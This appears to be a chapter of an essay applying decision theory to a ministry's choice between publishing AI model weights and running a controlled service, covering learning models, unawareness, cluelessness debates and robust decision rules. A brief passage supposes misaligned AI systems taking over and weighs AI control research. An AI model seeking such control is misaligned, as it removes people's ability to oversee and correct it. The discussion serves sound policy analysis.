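In the ministry's calculation, the service provides the evidence, and publishing provides none that the ministry can use in time. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher had similarly assumed that information about the consequences of development arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops. They call this *independent learning*. The published version, *Quasi-Option Value* (1987), finds that the value stays positive under a surprisingly wide range of other assumptions. But a positive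 value doesn't always make waiting the best choice, as the case with p at 90% shows, and economists who study AI have reached opposite conclusions about whether it is.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume independent learning. In their model, an economy of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, each sector using the new technology has some probability of being unable to switch back, and the damage is proportional to the technology's capability at that point. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

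A sector should switch once

gain in output today > μ × λ × η × (loss if the sector is trapped),

where μ is the current probability that a disaster lies ahead, λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike if so, and η is the chance of being trapped. Belief in a disaster falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). For their illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20%, set λ at 5% a year and η at one half, and let damages range from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 quiet years μ is down to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

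The best path for adopting a new technology is slow at first and then accelerates. A better technology should spread more slowly, because its possible damage grows with its capability and the loss from a short delay is small compared with a very large future benefit. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year against 2% for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. At 3.8%, it takes almost 60. Slower adoption of a better technology is best only when the damage exceeds the benefit. Private companies would adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government could improve on this by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

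I would not put much weight on the 40 and 60 years, though the direction of the result is more robust. The two technologies start out equally good, so at first nobody loses anything by waiting. By the formula above, no sector should switch for about the first 18 years in the slower case, or the first nine in the faster one. In the ministry's example, though, publishing a harmless model is better than the service from the first day. The assumption that a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear also makes watching for one very slow.

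Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, changes one assumption so that people discover harm only by using the technology. The model has two periods. Adoption brings a benefit b per unit and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage d. If a fraction x of the economy adopts in the first period, the chance of discovering a real harm by the end of that period is also x.

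Suppose adoption is reversible, b is 1, d is 2, and the future counts as much as the present. A planner who ignored learning would adopt only if the probability of harm, μ, were below b/d, or 50%. But adopting everywhere reveals whether adoption is harmful, and the planner can then stop if it is. The expected total is b − μd + (1 − μ)b, which is positive when μ is below about 67%. So a planner who thinks harm is 60% likely should adopt everywhere for one period, accepting an expected loss of 0.2 now for an expected gain of 0.4 later.

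If adoption is irreversible, the possibility of learning can either lower or raise first-period adoption. With the same numbers, a planner who put the probability of harm at 40% would adopt everywhere if learning were impossible, but should adopt at only 75% when learning is possible, to limit how much adoption it could not reverse. A planner who put the probability at 52% would adopt nothing without learning, but should adopt at about 46% with it, to find out whether the technology is harmful. Gans compares these results with those for "lab learning", Gans's name for Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption. The table shows how each kind of learning changes first-period adoption. An optimist here is a planner who would adopt without any learning, and a pessimist is one who would not.

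| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Faster | Slower for an optimist, sometimes faster for a pessimist |
| In the laboratory, or simply with time | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that they kept learning separate from adoption mostly for simplicity, and that early adoption may make learning easier. Gans agrees that irreversibility is a reason for anyone inclined to adopt to be cautious. They disagree about whether people can find the harm without using the technology, which probably depends on the harm. Gans suggests that laboratory tests work where the process under test behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as with drugs and building materials. They work badly where the harm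 depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm can look harmless in a short trial and still change how millions of people behave.

This is a reason for the ministry to make the service large as well as early. A service lets people make real use of the model, and the ministry can switch it off, at least at the start. Gans's argument for speed applies to the service, and the caution that Acemoglu and Lensman argue for applies to the weights.

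### Learning both ways

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that decides how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. Like real organisations, the company learns both by scaling up and by waiting at its current scale. These two ways of learning can interact, since some side effects appear only once many people have used a technology for a long time.

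The regulator in this model has a harder problem than Gans's planner. The company knows at least as much as the regulator does, and it wants to take more risk than society would like because it captures a large share of the gains or escapes some of the harm. The regulator does not know exactly what the company knows or wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator can get the best possible guarantee against the worst case with an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on scale that changes as public information arrives. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale the technology if it were in charge and had only the public information.

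The reasoning is roughly that a company that would go faster is held at the cap, so society gets what the regulator would have chosen. A company that chooses to stay below the cap presumably has private reasons for caution. Because it is by nature less cautious than society, anything that worries it enough to slow down should worry society more, so the regulator can safely let it go slower. If the number of possible scales is finite, this is also the only one of the rules with the same guarantee that the regulator would never later have reason to abandon.

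That argument fails if the company is more cautious than society. A cap cannot speed up a developer that withholds a useful medical model for fear of lawsuits. The ministry may also be more cautious than society, since many of the options it would close by never publishing belong to hospitals and researchers. The proof also assumes that the regulator can measure scale and enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should set them.

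Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, looks at a single company that can deploy an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait. Tewari works at a firm that invests in AI, and the numbers in the paper are illustrative. If the company deploys fully, it earns money at once but benefits only partly from later improvements in AI, because it has built its systems around today's models. If it waits, it spends nothing but also learns nothing. A pilot costs money and earns none, but it makes the company better at using later models.

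Faster progress in AI can make immediate deployment less attractive and a pilot more attractive. In one illustration, a company whose system would capture 20% of later improvements gets −0.098 from deploying, 0.117 from a pilot and 0.014 from waiting. If a more flexible design lets it capture 80%, deploying is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. Great uncertainty is not enough to justify a pilot, which beats waiting exactly when the skill it builds adds more to the later decision than the pilot costs.

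Tewari's pilot builds a known amount of skill but, unlike the trials in the other three models, does not reveal whether the technology is harmful. The ministry's trial might both build skill and reveal harm. Its staff could learn how to test a model, handle complaints and respond to an attack, and they would keep those skills if the ministry replaced the model. The value of those skills would add to the 14.8.

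### Checking the assumptions

All four models are theoretical, and nobody has estimated their learning rates from data on AI. A decision-maker can still check which set of assumptions better fits their case.

The assumption that adoption is reversible is the easiest to test. The ministry can announce that it will switch the service off for a weekend, then see who objects and what stops working. If a benefits office cannot pay anyone on Monday, adoption has become irreversible, and the argument for expanding the service quickly is weaker. The test is worth repeating because dependence on the service grows.

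The ministry can find out whether a pilot builds lasting skill by giving its staff a different model after three months and asking them to repeat their safety tests on it. If they have to start again, they have learned about one model and little else, and Tewari's case for a pilot over waiting mostly disappears.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's assumption about the company's appetite for risk is harder to check, but a regulator can ask who would pay for any damage. A developer that would keep the profits and could leave most of the damage to others fits their model, though one that faces unlimited liability may not. The regulator can also check whether it would notice a breach of the cap, for instance by comparing a developer's reported scale with its purchases of computing power.

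Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about where evidence of harm comes from, and the ministry can investigate this by looking at other people's models. Suppose its officials list 20 harms that earlier published models have caused and find out how each was first noticed. In this invented tally, testers found 5 before anyone outside had access, 6 came to light while the developer was running a controlled service, and 9 appeared only after outsiders had the weights. A year's trial would then have caught 11 of the 20, or 55%. That is below the 63% the ministry needs if its only evidence of safety is a year in which no harm appears, so on these payoffs it should publish now or find a better test.

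The ministry could run a better test by having its own team strip the safeguards from a copy of the model, on machines with no outside connection, and try to misuse it. If that would have caught 3 of the remaining 9 harms, the detection rate rises to 70%, and waiting is worth 12.9, compared with 12.5 for publishing. The true rates are probably lower, because the tally leaves out harms that nobody has noticed yet. The tally also relies on other developers having published first. A ministry can learn a lot from their releases without taking the risk itself, but if every developer waited, none of them would learn the things that can be learned only from a release.

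## Allowing for possibilities nobody has thought of

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected about 6 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to produce tritium, which feeds the fusion reaction, and they treated lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium, as inert. But fast neutrons from the explosion split the lithium-7 too, producing much more tritium. Fallout reached people on Rongelap, an atoll about 100 miles away, and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone.

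The designers had a range of estimates as well as a best guess, but none of these covered a reaction that their model left out. More careful work with the same model would have made the 6 more precise but no closer to 15. The ministry's figures have the same weakness. Its officials gave the model a 70% chance of being harmless and a 30% chance of being harmful in the way they had described, which adds up to 100% and leaves no probability for any other outcome.

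Philosophers took up this problem fairly recently. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call it limited awareness. In their definition, people are aware of a possibility if they could factor it into a decision without gathering more evidence or thinking further. Unawareness therefore includes both absent-mindedness and cases where nobody yet has the concepts. Castle Bravo seems to fall somewhere between the two, since the designers knew that the lithium-7 was there.

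A possibility nobody considered can count for or against a choice. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a conservationist who releases a moth to eat an invasive cactus without considering that it might eat native plants instead. (A real release of this kind worked in Australia in the 1920s, but introductions of some other species went less well.) Their opposite case is Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904, when importing coal looked like a workable alternative. The builders chose well, but they did not know one of the best reasons for their choice, coal's effect on the climate.

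### A place on the list for everything else

One fix is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "something not on our list", and give it some of the probability. If the officials give it 10%, the chance of a harmless model falls to 63% and the chance of a harmful one to 27%.

They also need a payoff for it, which is harder. Take the simple version of the ministry's problem, in which it must choose permanently between publishing the model and running the service. With the earlier illustrative payoffs, publishing is 4 better than the service in the first year. In the second year it is 3.5 worse on average, if one of the two listed cases comes true. Let *g* be how much better publishing would be than the service in the unlisted case. The total advantage of publishing is then

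4 − 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1 × g = 0.85 + 0.1g,

so the ministry should publish unless *g* is below −8.5. For comparison, publishing is 4 better in the second year if the model is harmless and 21 worse if it is harmful.

Nobody can look up *g*, but the officials can discuss it. It is probably negative, because the ministry can respond to a surprise by changing the service but cannot change copies that strangers hold. But strangers who hold the weights might find valuable uses that nobody in the ministry would have imagined. The officials have to judge whether the balance is worse than −8.5. If they leave out the catch-all, they make that judgement without noticing, because they assume that the unlisted cases are, on average, like the listed ones.

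The 10% does have some basis. Steele and Stefánsson point out that people can often predict that they will become aware of something new, even when they can't predict what it will be, and that they learn which situations tend to produce surprises. New and radical technologies tend to produce them. The book's main example is solar radiation management, a proposal for cooling the planet, whose own supporters admit that scientists can't currently predict all the effects of using it worldwide. By the same reasoning, an official should give the catch-all a larger share when publishing a new kind of model than when renewing a software licence.

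### How a new possibility changes old beliefs

When somebody eventually thinks of one of the missing possibilities, the officials have to assign it a probability. Bayes' rule tells people how to revise their beliefs when they learn that something already on their list is true or false, but it does not cover adding something new to the list. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this, known as *reverse Bayesianism*, which reduces the probabilities of the old possibilities by the same proportion so that their relative odds stay the same.

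Suppose the officials have listed three ways the year-long trial might fail: theft of the weights (60%), a rival's release (30%) and the loss of key engineers (10%). A lawyer then mentions that a court might shut the service down, which nobody had considered. The officials have to estimate the probability of this themselves, because the rule does not determine it. If they choose 20%, they multiply each old figure by 0.8 and get 48%, 24% and 8%, so theft is still twice as likely as a rival's release.

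This seems sensible when the new possibility has no bearing on the old ones, but often it has. Imagine that a university's account sends the service thousands of strange requests overnight. The officials want to know whether a thief has taken over the account. Thefts are rare, so before that night they would have put the chance at 5%. They think a thief would behave like this 80% of the time, whereas the real owner, typing requests by hand, would do so only 1% of the time. The probability of a thief is therefore

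(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 81%.

Then a colleague points out that researchers sometimes write programs that send requests automatically. If that raises the chance of such a night under the real owner from 1% to 10%, the probability of a thief falls from about 80% to 30%, although nobody has collected any new evidence about the account. The new possibility falls under an existing hypothesis, that the real owner was using the account, and makes that hypothesis a better explanation of what the officials had already seen.

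Steele and Stefánsson also deny that the rule holds in general, and accept that growing awareness can change a person's beliefs radically and unpredictably. So anyone at the ministry who adds an entry to the list should also reread the old entries instead of just scaling them down.

### Wanting a larger menu

In 1979 the economist David Kreps studied how people choose between *menus*, meaning sets of options from which they will pick something later. People who are certain of their future tastes should value a menu only for its best item. If they know they will want A, the menu {A, B} is worth no more to them than {A}. So anyone who strictly prefers {A, B} to both {A} and {B} must be allowing for a change of taste.

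Kreps proved that this holds quite generally. His first condition is that a person never prefers a menu to a larger one that contains it. The second is that if adding some items to a menu does not improve it, adding them to a bigger version of that menu does not help either. Anyone whose preferences meet both conditions chooses as if the value of a menu M were

V(M) = Σₛ max U(x, s), with the maximum taken over the items x in M,

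where each *s* is a possible future taste and U(x, s) is the value of item *x* to a person with that taste.

For example, suppose there are two equally likely tastes. Under the first, A is worth 10 and B is worth 4. Under the second, A is worth 2 and B is worth 8. Either item alone is worth 6 on average, but the menu with both is worth 9, because the person will take A under the first taste and B under the second. The difference of 3 has the same form as quasi-option value. To calculate quasi-option value, though, the officials first had to list what they might learn. Kreps starts from the person's choices and derives the list of tastes from them. A minister who wants to keep publication possible, but can't name a reason for ever using the option, may therefore be consistent.

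The theorem does not show that the minister is wise. Many different sets of tastes and weights fit the same choices, so nobody can use the theorem to work out how likely a change of mind is or how much flexibility is worth. It would also fit some people who simply hate losing options, as the players in Shin and Ariely's game seemed to. And the theorem deals only with menus of options that somebody has already thought of.

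### Whether far-reaching choices can be compared at all

Impartial altruists want to do what is best for everyone, counting each person's or animal's welfare equally wherever and whenever they live. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that these altruists have no grounds for preferring one strategy to another based on its total consequences.

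The argument starts from how vague our descriptions of the future are. A single entry on a list, "Misaligned superintelligence takes over", covers both worlds in which AI systems turn everything within reach into paperclips and worlds in which they leave people 1% of it. To value the entry, somebody has to decide how much weight to give each version. DiGiovanni supposes that one reasonable set of beliefs gives two such versions weights of 0.8 and 0.2, while another reverses those weights.

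The effect is easy to see with invented values. Say that a strategy leads to a vague outcome covering two cases, one worth +10 and the other −20, and that doing nothing is worth 0. The two sets of weights give

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4 and 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−20) = −14.

The strategy is better than doing nothing if the good case has a weight above two-thirds, and worse if the weight is lower. If the evidence does not show which side of two-thirds the weight is on, picking a number such as 0.7 hides that uncertainty. DiGiovanni therefore keeps the whole range of reasonable weights and counts one strategy as better than another only if it has the higher expected value under all of them. Decision theorists call this the *maximality rule*. Under this rule, the strategy and doing nothing are incomparable.

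Incomparable options are different from equal ones. If the two options were equal, a small extra benefit to one would make it better. But adding a guaranteed benefit of 1 to the strategy, whose range is −14 to 4, only shifts that range to −13 to 5. It still includes 0, so the options remain incomparable. For this reason, DiGiovanni does not accept that people can just bet on the weak evidence they have.

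One reason to think the weights are so loose is the catch-all, which covers the possibilities nobody has thought of. Suppose a campaigner for the welfare of digital minds learns that the campaign might win sympathy for misaligned AI systems and help them take over. The campaigner should presumably become more pessimistic about the considerations still missing, but how much more depends on how people come to think of considerations, which isn't random. Enthusiasts tend to think of reasons to act, and cautious people tend to think of reasons not to. What people think of also depends on what their friends happen to be reading.

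The other reason is that dividing the future into finer categories does not help enough. The number of categories grows exponentially with the number of features used to define them. With ten yes-or-no features there are 1,024 categories, and each still contains both good and bad futures.

DiGiovanni considers AI control, which means preventing AI systems from doing damage even if their goals are wrong. For such a strategy to be robust, the result it aims at has to be better, and the work has to bring that result about without also causing something worse. Control research might make companies complacent, for instance. DiGiovanni guesses that it could change the probability that AI systems permanently take charge by anything from −2 to +1 percentage points, and acknowledges that these figures are made up, but more precise ones would be no better founded.

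### Three ways out that may not work

The most natural reply is that the missing considerations cancel by *symmetry*, because if we know nothing about them, they are as likely to favour one strategy as the other. DiGiovanni answers that we do know something about them, since each discovery is evidence about what else might be missing, and so are the known biases in how people search. This evidence points in several directions, and there is no reason to think that it balances exactly, so assuming that it does would mean inventing another number.

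That seems right as far as it goes. With a fair coin, the choice between heads and tails is symmetrical because nobody has any reason to favour heads. An official who has found five unexpected objections to publishing and two unexpected advantages is not in that position, even if they cannot say what to conclude.

Another reply is to focus on lock-in. If an event in the next few decades could fix the course of the future, people can try to influence that event without predicting the million years that follow. DiGiovanni considers this one of the better replies but thinks it fails on both kinds of robustness. We picture the possible end states so roughly that we can't be sure which is better for everyone. The events are also unprecedented, so we can't be confident of pushing in the intended direction. Working to prevent one kind of lock-in may also make another kind more likely.

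People can also try *capacity-building*, which means leaving money, knowledge or influence to successors who will understand more. DiGiovanni grants that this could help the successors find better strategies or carry them out more effectively, but objects that it has side effects of its own. A movement that warns about a powerful technology can attract people who want to build it. Even quietly saving money may encourage others to save instead of paying for something urgent. The objection holds even if such effects are unlikely, as long as nobody can say whether they outweigh the benefits on a cosmic scale.

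DiGiovanni limits the argument to consequences "on a cosmic scale", and accepts that people can often estimate the effects of local decisions closely enough to choose. A hospital that wants to run a model without sending patient records elsewhere, for example, will know within a year whether it can. The argument also doesn't affect other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion. So it challenges a ministry that publishes a model "because this is best for the long-run future", but is a much weaker objection to publishing because hospitals need the model and the known dangers look manageable.

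### Replies from the 2026 competition

In August 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, held a competition for critiques of the argument. It drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). The three judges awarded prizes but withheld the largest, worth up to $50,000, because no essay had significantly changed their minds. Their verdict is weaker evidence than it may appear, because one judge was DiGiovanni and another was Jesse Clifton, whom DiGiovanni credits with key points in the argument.

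Elliott Thornley's first-prize essay accepts most of the argument but denies that it leaves *everything* incomparable. In an invented example, a ministry is choosing between three defence programmes. The first is worth 10 if attackers mostly use open models and nothing otherwise. The second has the opposite payoffs, and the third is worth 1 either way. Officials can say only that the probability that attackers will mostly use open models is between 5% and 95%. Neither of the first two programmes beats the third at every probability in that range, since the expected value of each could be as low as 0.5. But tossing a coin to choose between the first two has an expected value of 5 whatever the probability is, so the ministry has a reason to reject the third.

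Thornley concludes that people should avoid options that are not best under any reasonable set of beliefs, and may choose any option that is uniquely best under at least one. In comments published by Aldred and Tremlett, Clifton called this a neat argument but objected that being best under one set of beliefs is very weak support, because the same option may look terrible under another. The example with values of +10 and −20 supports this objection. Acting is uniquely best when the good case has a weight of 0.8, and doing nothing is uniquely best when it has a weight of 0.2, so Thornley's rule permits both. The rule is useful for removing some poor options, but it does not settle whether to act in this example.

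*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (Vinding, 2026) argues against the maximality rule. In Vinding's example, a group is about to be tortured for life, and someone can take an action whose expected effect ranges from preventing all of the torture to adding a nanosecond of it. Under the maximality rule, that person has no reason to prefer the action to doing nothing. If a tiny piece of evidence then rules out the extra nanosecond, the action becomes strictly better. Vinding finds it hard to believe that so little evidence could matter so much when all the other evidence gave no reason to act.

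Vinding would let justification come in degrees. One simple measure, for an option whose expected value ranges from *a* below zero to *b* above it, compared with doing nothing, is

D = (a + b)/(b − a).

The ratio runs from −1 to 1. For a range of −1 to 100, it is 0.98. For a range of −14 to 4, it is −10/18, or −0.56, so the evidence leans towards doing nothing.

This idea is attractive, and the torture case is a serious problem for the maximality rule. But the measure depends entirely on the two ends of the range, and DiGiovanni replied that these may be hopelessly vague too. If the lowest reasonable weight for the good case were 0.6 instead of 0.2, the range would be −2 to 4 and D would be +0.33. Officials who could not choose between 0.2 and 0.6 would not know which option the evidence favored.

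Clifton raised a different problem with the more general version of the measure, which ranks two options by the midpoints of their ranges. Adding the same background event to both can reverse the ranking. Vinding gives a case with four reasonable sets of beliefs, under which option A is worth 1, −1, −1 and −1 and option B is worth 0, 0, 0 and −2. A's range is −1 to 1 and B's is −2 to 0, so A ranks higher. Adding an unrelated event worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 changes A's range to −2 to 0 and B's to −1 to 1, so B ranks higher, although the difference between the options does not change under any set of beliefs. Vinding suggests that this may be acceptable and that better measures may exist. A minister would probably want a better measure before using this one, because an event that a policy cannot affect could change which policy ranks higher.

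The other second-prize essay, *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, a pseudonym, 2026), defends setting aside everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better and deciding on behalf of the rest. This matches how most officials already think. Hospitals clearly gain from publication, and nobody can tell how it would affect people in the year 3000, so officials would count the hospitals and set those people aside. But the approach may exclude too much. If the officials could not tell whether publication would leave the towns better or worse off, they would leave the towns out of the decision, however large the possible harm. DiGiovanni also doubts that the approach would give much guidance, because most actions are good for some far-future people and bad for others.

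West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, which made the shortlist, treats unawareness as unfinished thinking. Often people already have all the relevant facts and have not yet put them together. If so, they can estimate how much their minds will still change from how much they have been changing. Let *v* be the current estimate of how much better one option is than another, and let *R* be the expected total of all future movements in that estimate, squared. Careful thinkers cannot predict which way they will revise, since they would otherwise have revised already. The chance that further thought would reverse the ranking is then at most

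1/(1 + v²/R).

If v is 3 and R is 4, the limit is about 31%. If recent thinking has hardly moved the estimate and R is 1, the limit is 10%. Stockfish, a leading chess program, similarly keeps searching if its preferred move has changed recently and stops once the move has settled.

The formula is sound, but R is hard to estimate. West assumes that people think of the most important considerations first, at least by their own judgment, so that later ones matter less and less. Pedro Afonso, commenting on the essay, objected that chess programs' rules of thumb are reliable because developers tuned them on huge numbers of similar games, whereas nobody has lived through similar futures. West concedes that the method covers only reflection on information people already have. Castle Bravo shows that this limit is serious. The designers' estimate could have been stable for months, giving a tiny R,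 because they were missing a fact about lithium-7 that they had not measured.

*A case for ignoring unawareness* (Crisford, 2026) recommends ignoring the problem, because if the argument from unawareness is right, we have no good reason to do anything in particular, so we may as well assume the argument is wrong. The reply is that people have other reasons to act, including duties and loyalties, and that the argument makes those more important.

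None of the replies gives impartial altruists a reliable way to rank strategies by their effects on the whole future, and on that question DiGiovanni seems to have the stronger argument so far. The maximality rule is harder to defend, since it treats a nearly unanimous case and an evenly divided one alike. But few ministries have to rank strategies by their effects on the whole future. Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, suggests starting with a case that nobody finds puzzling, such as whether to press a button that would certainly cause a catastrophe, then adding realistic complications one at a time and noting where the answer stops being clear. The officials could start with a model that certainly gives anyone the means to cause a pandemic, which they would all refuse to publish. They could then add the uncertainties about the actual model (the instructions might not work,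 the towns might have defences, a rival might publish anyway) and see which one makes them hesitate, and it may well be one they can investigate.

### Slack, small failures and a record of surprises

An official cannot prepare for a particular danger that nobody has imagined, but some preparations help against many dangers at once. One is *slack*, which is money, staff or time without an assigned purpose. If ten engineers out of a hundred have no fixed project, they can deal with whatever goes wrong, even if nobody predicted it. But they will look idle to a finance department in any month when nothing goes wrong.

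Slack also helps with only some kinds of surprise. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the yield. Castle Bravo was 2.5 times as powerful as expected, so a safety margin of about 36% on distance would have covered the extra blast but not the fallout, which the wind carried much farther. Spare people and money help with more kinds of surprise than a margin on one measurement does, because the ministry can move them to a different kind of problem.

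The ministry can also prefer choices whose failures are small and easy to see. For example, it could open the service to 100 users, then 1,000, then 10,000. Suppose an unforeseen fault seriously harms one user in every 1,000, independently of the others. The chance that it harms at least one of the first 100 users is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 users and to 95% with about 3,000. If the ministry opened the service to a million users at once, the fault would harm about 1,000 of them, possibly before anyone understood what was happening.

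A staged trial works only if somebody recognises the harm when it occurs. Automatic monitoring finds the faults its designers thought of, so the ministry also needs people to read complaints that fit no category. A staged trial will miss harms that appear only when millions of people use a model, however closely officials watch the trial.

Finally, the ministry can keep a record of surprises. Whenever something important happens, an official notes whether it was on the list and whether it made the chosen course look better or worse. Comparing two teams' lists gives an estimate of what both have missed today, while this record shows how incomplete the ministry's past lists have been. If 8 of the last 12 important events were on no list, the officials should not treat the present list as nearly complete. If 7 of those 8 made publishing look worse, the people who write the lists are probably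 too optimistic about publishing. DiGiovanni says we cannot see this kind of bias from the inside, but the record reveals some of it in local matters.

In 1953 I. J. Good published a simple way to turn such a record into a probability, which he credited to Alan Turing. After sorting past incidents into kinds, the ministry divides the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once by the total number of incidents. The result estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a kind never seen before. If 6 of 24 incidents were the only one of their kind, the estimate is 6/24, or 25%. The method assumes that the next incident comes from the same source as the earlier ones, so the ministry should distrust it after a major change, such as the arrival of a much more capable model. It also doesn't estimate how large the next surprise will be, and it misses options that disappeared without anyone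 noticing.

If the recorded incidents are serious enough to change the result of the second year, the officials could still use the 25% instead of the 10% they first gave the catch-all. Publishing's advantage over the permanent service then becomes 4 − 0.75 × 3.5 + 0.25g, or 1.375 + 0.25g. This makes publishing the worse choice if unlisted events would leave it more than 5.5 behind the service. With the 10%, the limit was 8.5.

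## Choosing when probabilities cannot be agreed

So far the officials' calculations have assumed a 70% chance that the model is harmless. Suppose instead that one official puts the chance of harm at 5%, another puts it at 40%, and neither can show that the other is wrong. They need a way to choose without a shared probability, or at least to see how much the disagreement matters.

### Four rules

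The table repeats the illustrative payoffs from the earlier calculation and adds a future in which the model is harmless but a rival's model becomes the standard while the ministry waits. Each figure in brackets is a *regret*, the gap between a choice's payoff in a given future and the best payoff available in that future.

| Course | Harmless | Harmful | Harmless, but a rival becomes the standard | Largest regret |
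|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 (0) | −5 (17) | 20 (0) | 17 |
| Serve for a year, then decide | 16 (4) | 12 (0) | 12 (8) | 8 |
| Never publish | 12 (8) | 12 (0) | 12 (8) | 8 |

Waiting is never worse than never publishing and is better in one future, so it *dominates* never publishing. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report a near-consensus that a decision-maker should first discard dominated options. They see no single best way to choose among the rest, and quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who called situations with a best rule "rare and uninteresting".

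The most familiar rule is to maximise expected value using a best guess at the probabilities. If *h* is the probability that the model is harmful and *k* the probability of the rival future, publishing is worth 20 − 25*h* and waiting is worth 16 − 4*h* − 4*k*. With no rival, the ministry should publish only if harm is less than about 19% likely, as before. The official who puts harm at 5% would therefore publish, and the one who puts it at 40% would wait. The rule works well when people have grounds for a single probability, but without such grounds, whoever picks the number determines the choice. Dominitz and Manski call a strong belief without a credible basis "incredible certitude".

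Giving every future the same weight isn't neutral, because the best option can depend on how the futures are divided. With three equally likely futures, waiting is worth 13.3 and publishing 11.7. Splitting each of the two harmless futures by whether hospitals adopt the model quickly or slowly, without changing the payoffs, gives five futures. If these are weighted equally, publishing is worth 15 and waiting 13.6.

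*Maximin* means choosing the course with the best worst case. The worst result is −5 for publishing and 12 for both waiting and never publishing. The ministry has already discarded never publishing, so it would wait. The rule makes sense for someone who could not survive the worst case, but otherwise it leaves out too much. If publishing a harmless model were worth 2,000 instead of 20, the ministry would still wait. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy, finds that maximin decisions are often too conservative.

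The statistician Leonard Savage made a similar complaint in 1951 and suggested *minimax regret*, which means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. The officials used this rule earlier with the 70%, which they now drop. Waiting has a largest regret of 8, as does never publishing, while publishing has 17. Waiting wins the tie because it dominates never publishing. Unlike maximin, minimax regret takes account of what the ministry would miss by holding back, but it still gives a far-fetched future as much weight as a likely one.

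The maximality rule, which DiGiovanni applied to altruists, requires the least agreement. The officials reject a course only if another beats it under every *admissible* probability, meaning every one that they can't rule out. Suppose they admit any *h* from 5% to 40%, and always leave some chance that the model is harmless and no rival arrives. Waiting then beats never publishing under every admissible probability, so they reject never publishing. Publishing beats waiting at 5% but loses to it at 40%, so they reject neither. This represents the disagreement accurately, but the minister still has to choose between the two courses that the officials were arguing about.

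### Adding a line to the table

Minimax regret looks decisive here, with 8 against 17. The result is much less secure than it looks, because it depends on which futures and courses somebody happened to list. Each of the following invented additions changes the answer:

- *A missed harm.* The model is harmful, but the trial year passes quietly and the ministry publishes. Waiting yields −9, publishing now −5 and never publishing 12.
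- *An early attack.* Attackers using other models hit hospitals and towns during the trial, and people who already had the ministry's weights could have defended themselves. Publishing yields 18 and the other two courses −2.
- *A crash programme.* This is a new course of action, in which the ministry publishes now and pays companies to build the model into everything. It yields 30 in both harmless futures and −60 in the harmful one.

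| Added to the original table | Publish now | Serve, then decide | Never publish | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 8 | 8 | Serve, then decide |
| The missed harm | 17 | 21 | 8 | Never publish |
| The early attack | 17 | 20 | 20 | Publish now |
| The crash programme | 17 | 18 | 18 | Publish now |

The crash programme is the strangest of these. Nobody following the rule would choose it, because its largest regret is 72, but adding it moves the ministry from waiting to publishing. It raises the best possible result in the harmless futures, which increases the regret from waiting. Counting a new option is reasonable if the ministry might take it, since the option then shows how much the ministry is giving up. This reasoning is weak for an option that everyone rejects, and an official who wanted to publish could propose the crash programme just to change the result. Expected value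 and maximin avoid this weakness because adding an option nobody would choose doesn't change how they rank the others.

The missed harm also shows that discarding dominated options can be risky. The option of never publishing looked dominated only because the first table had no future in which the trial misleads the ministry. Dominitz and Manski warn that people will discard options they should have kept if their list of futures is unrealistically short, and keep options they could have discarded if it is unrealistically long. All four rules also deal only with what Dominitz and Manski call "known unknowns", so a future that nobody has thought of can't affect the results.

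### Robust Decision Making

If a single extra future can reverse the choice, it may be better to test many futures and find out what makes each course fail. Analysts at RAND developed a method for this called *Robust Decision Making*. Its aim is a *robust policy*, one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures, whether or not it is best in any of them. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as running the usual analysis backwards. Instead of starting from a forecast and deriving a plan, analysts start from a plan and look for the futures that would break it. For the ministry, the steps would be:

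1. Frame the problem. The participants agree on their goals, the courses open to them, what is uncertain, and a model that connects these. The ministry might count any result below 10 as a failure.
2. Run each course through many futures. Five uncertain quantities with ten possible values each give 100,000 combinations, so analysts usually run a sample.
3. Find the conditions under which a course fails. A program searches the results for a short description that separates the failures from the successes. The year of service fails if the model is harmful *and* the trial misses it, or if attackers strike before defenders have the weights.
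4. Revise the course to deal with those conditions. The ministry could have its own team try to misuse the model on isolated machines, and give hospital and town security staff early access to the service.
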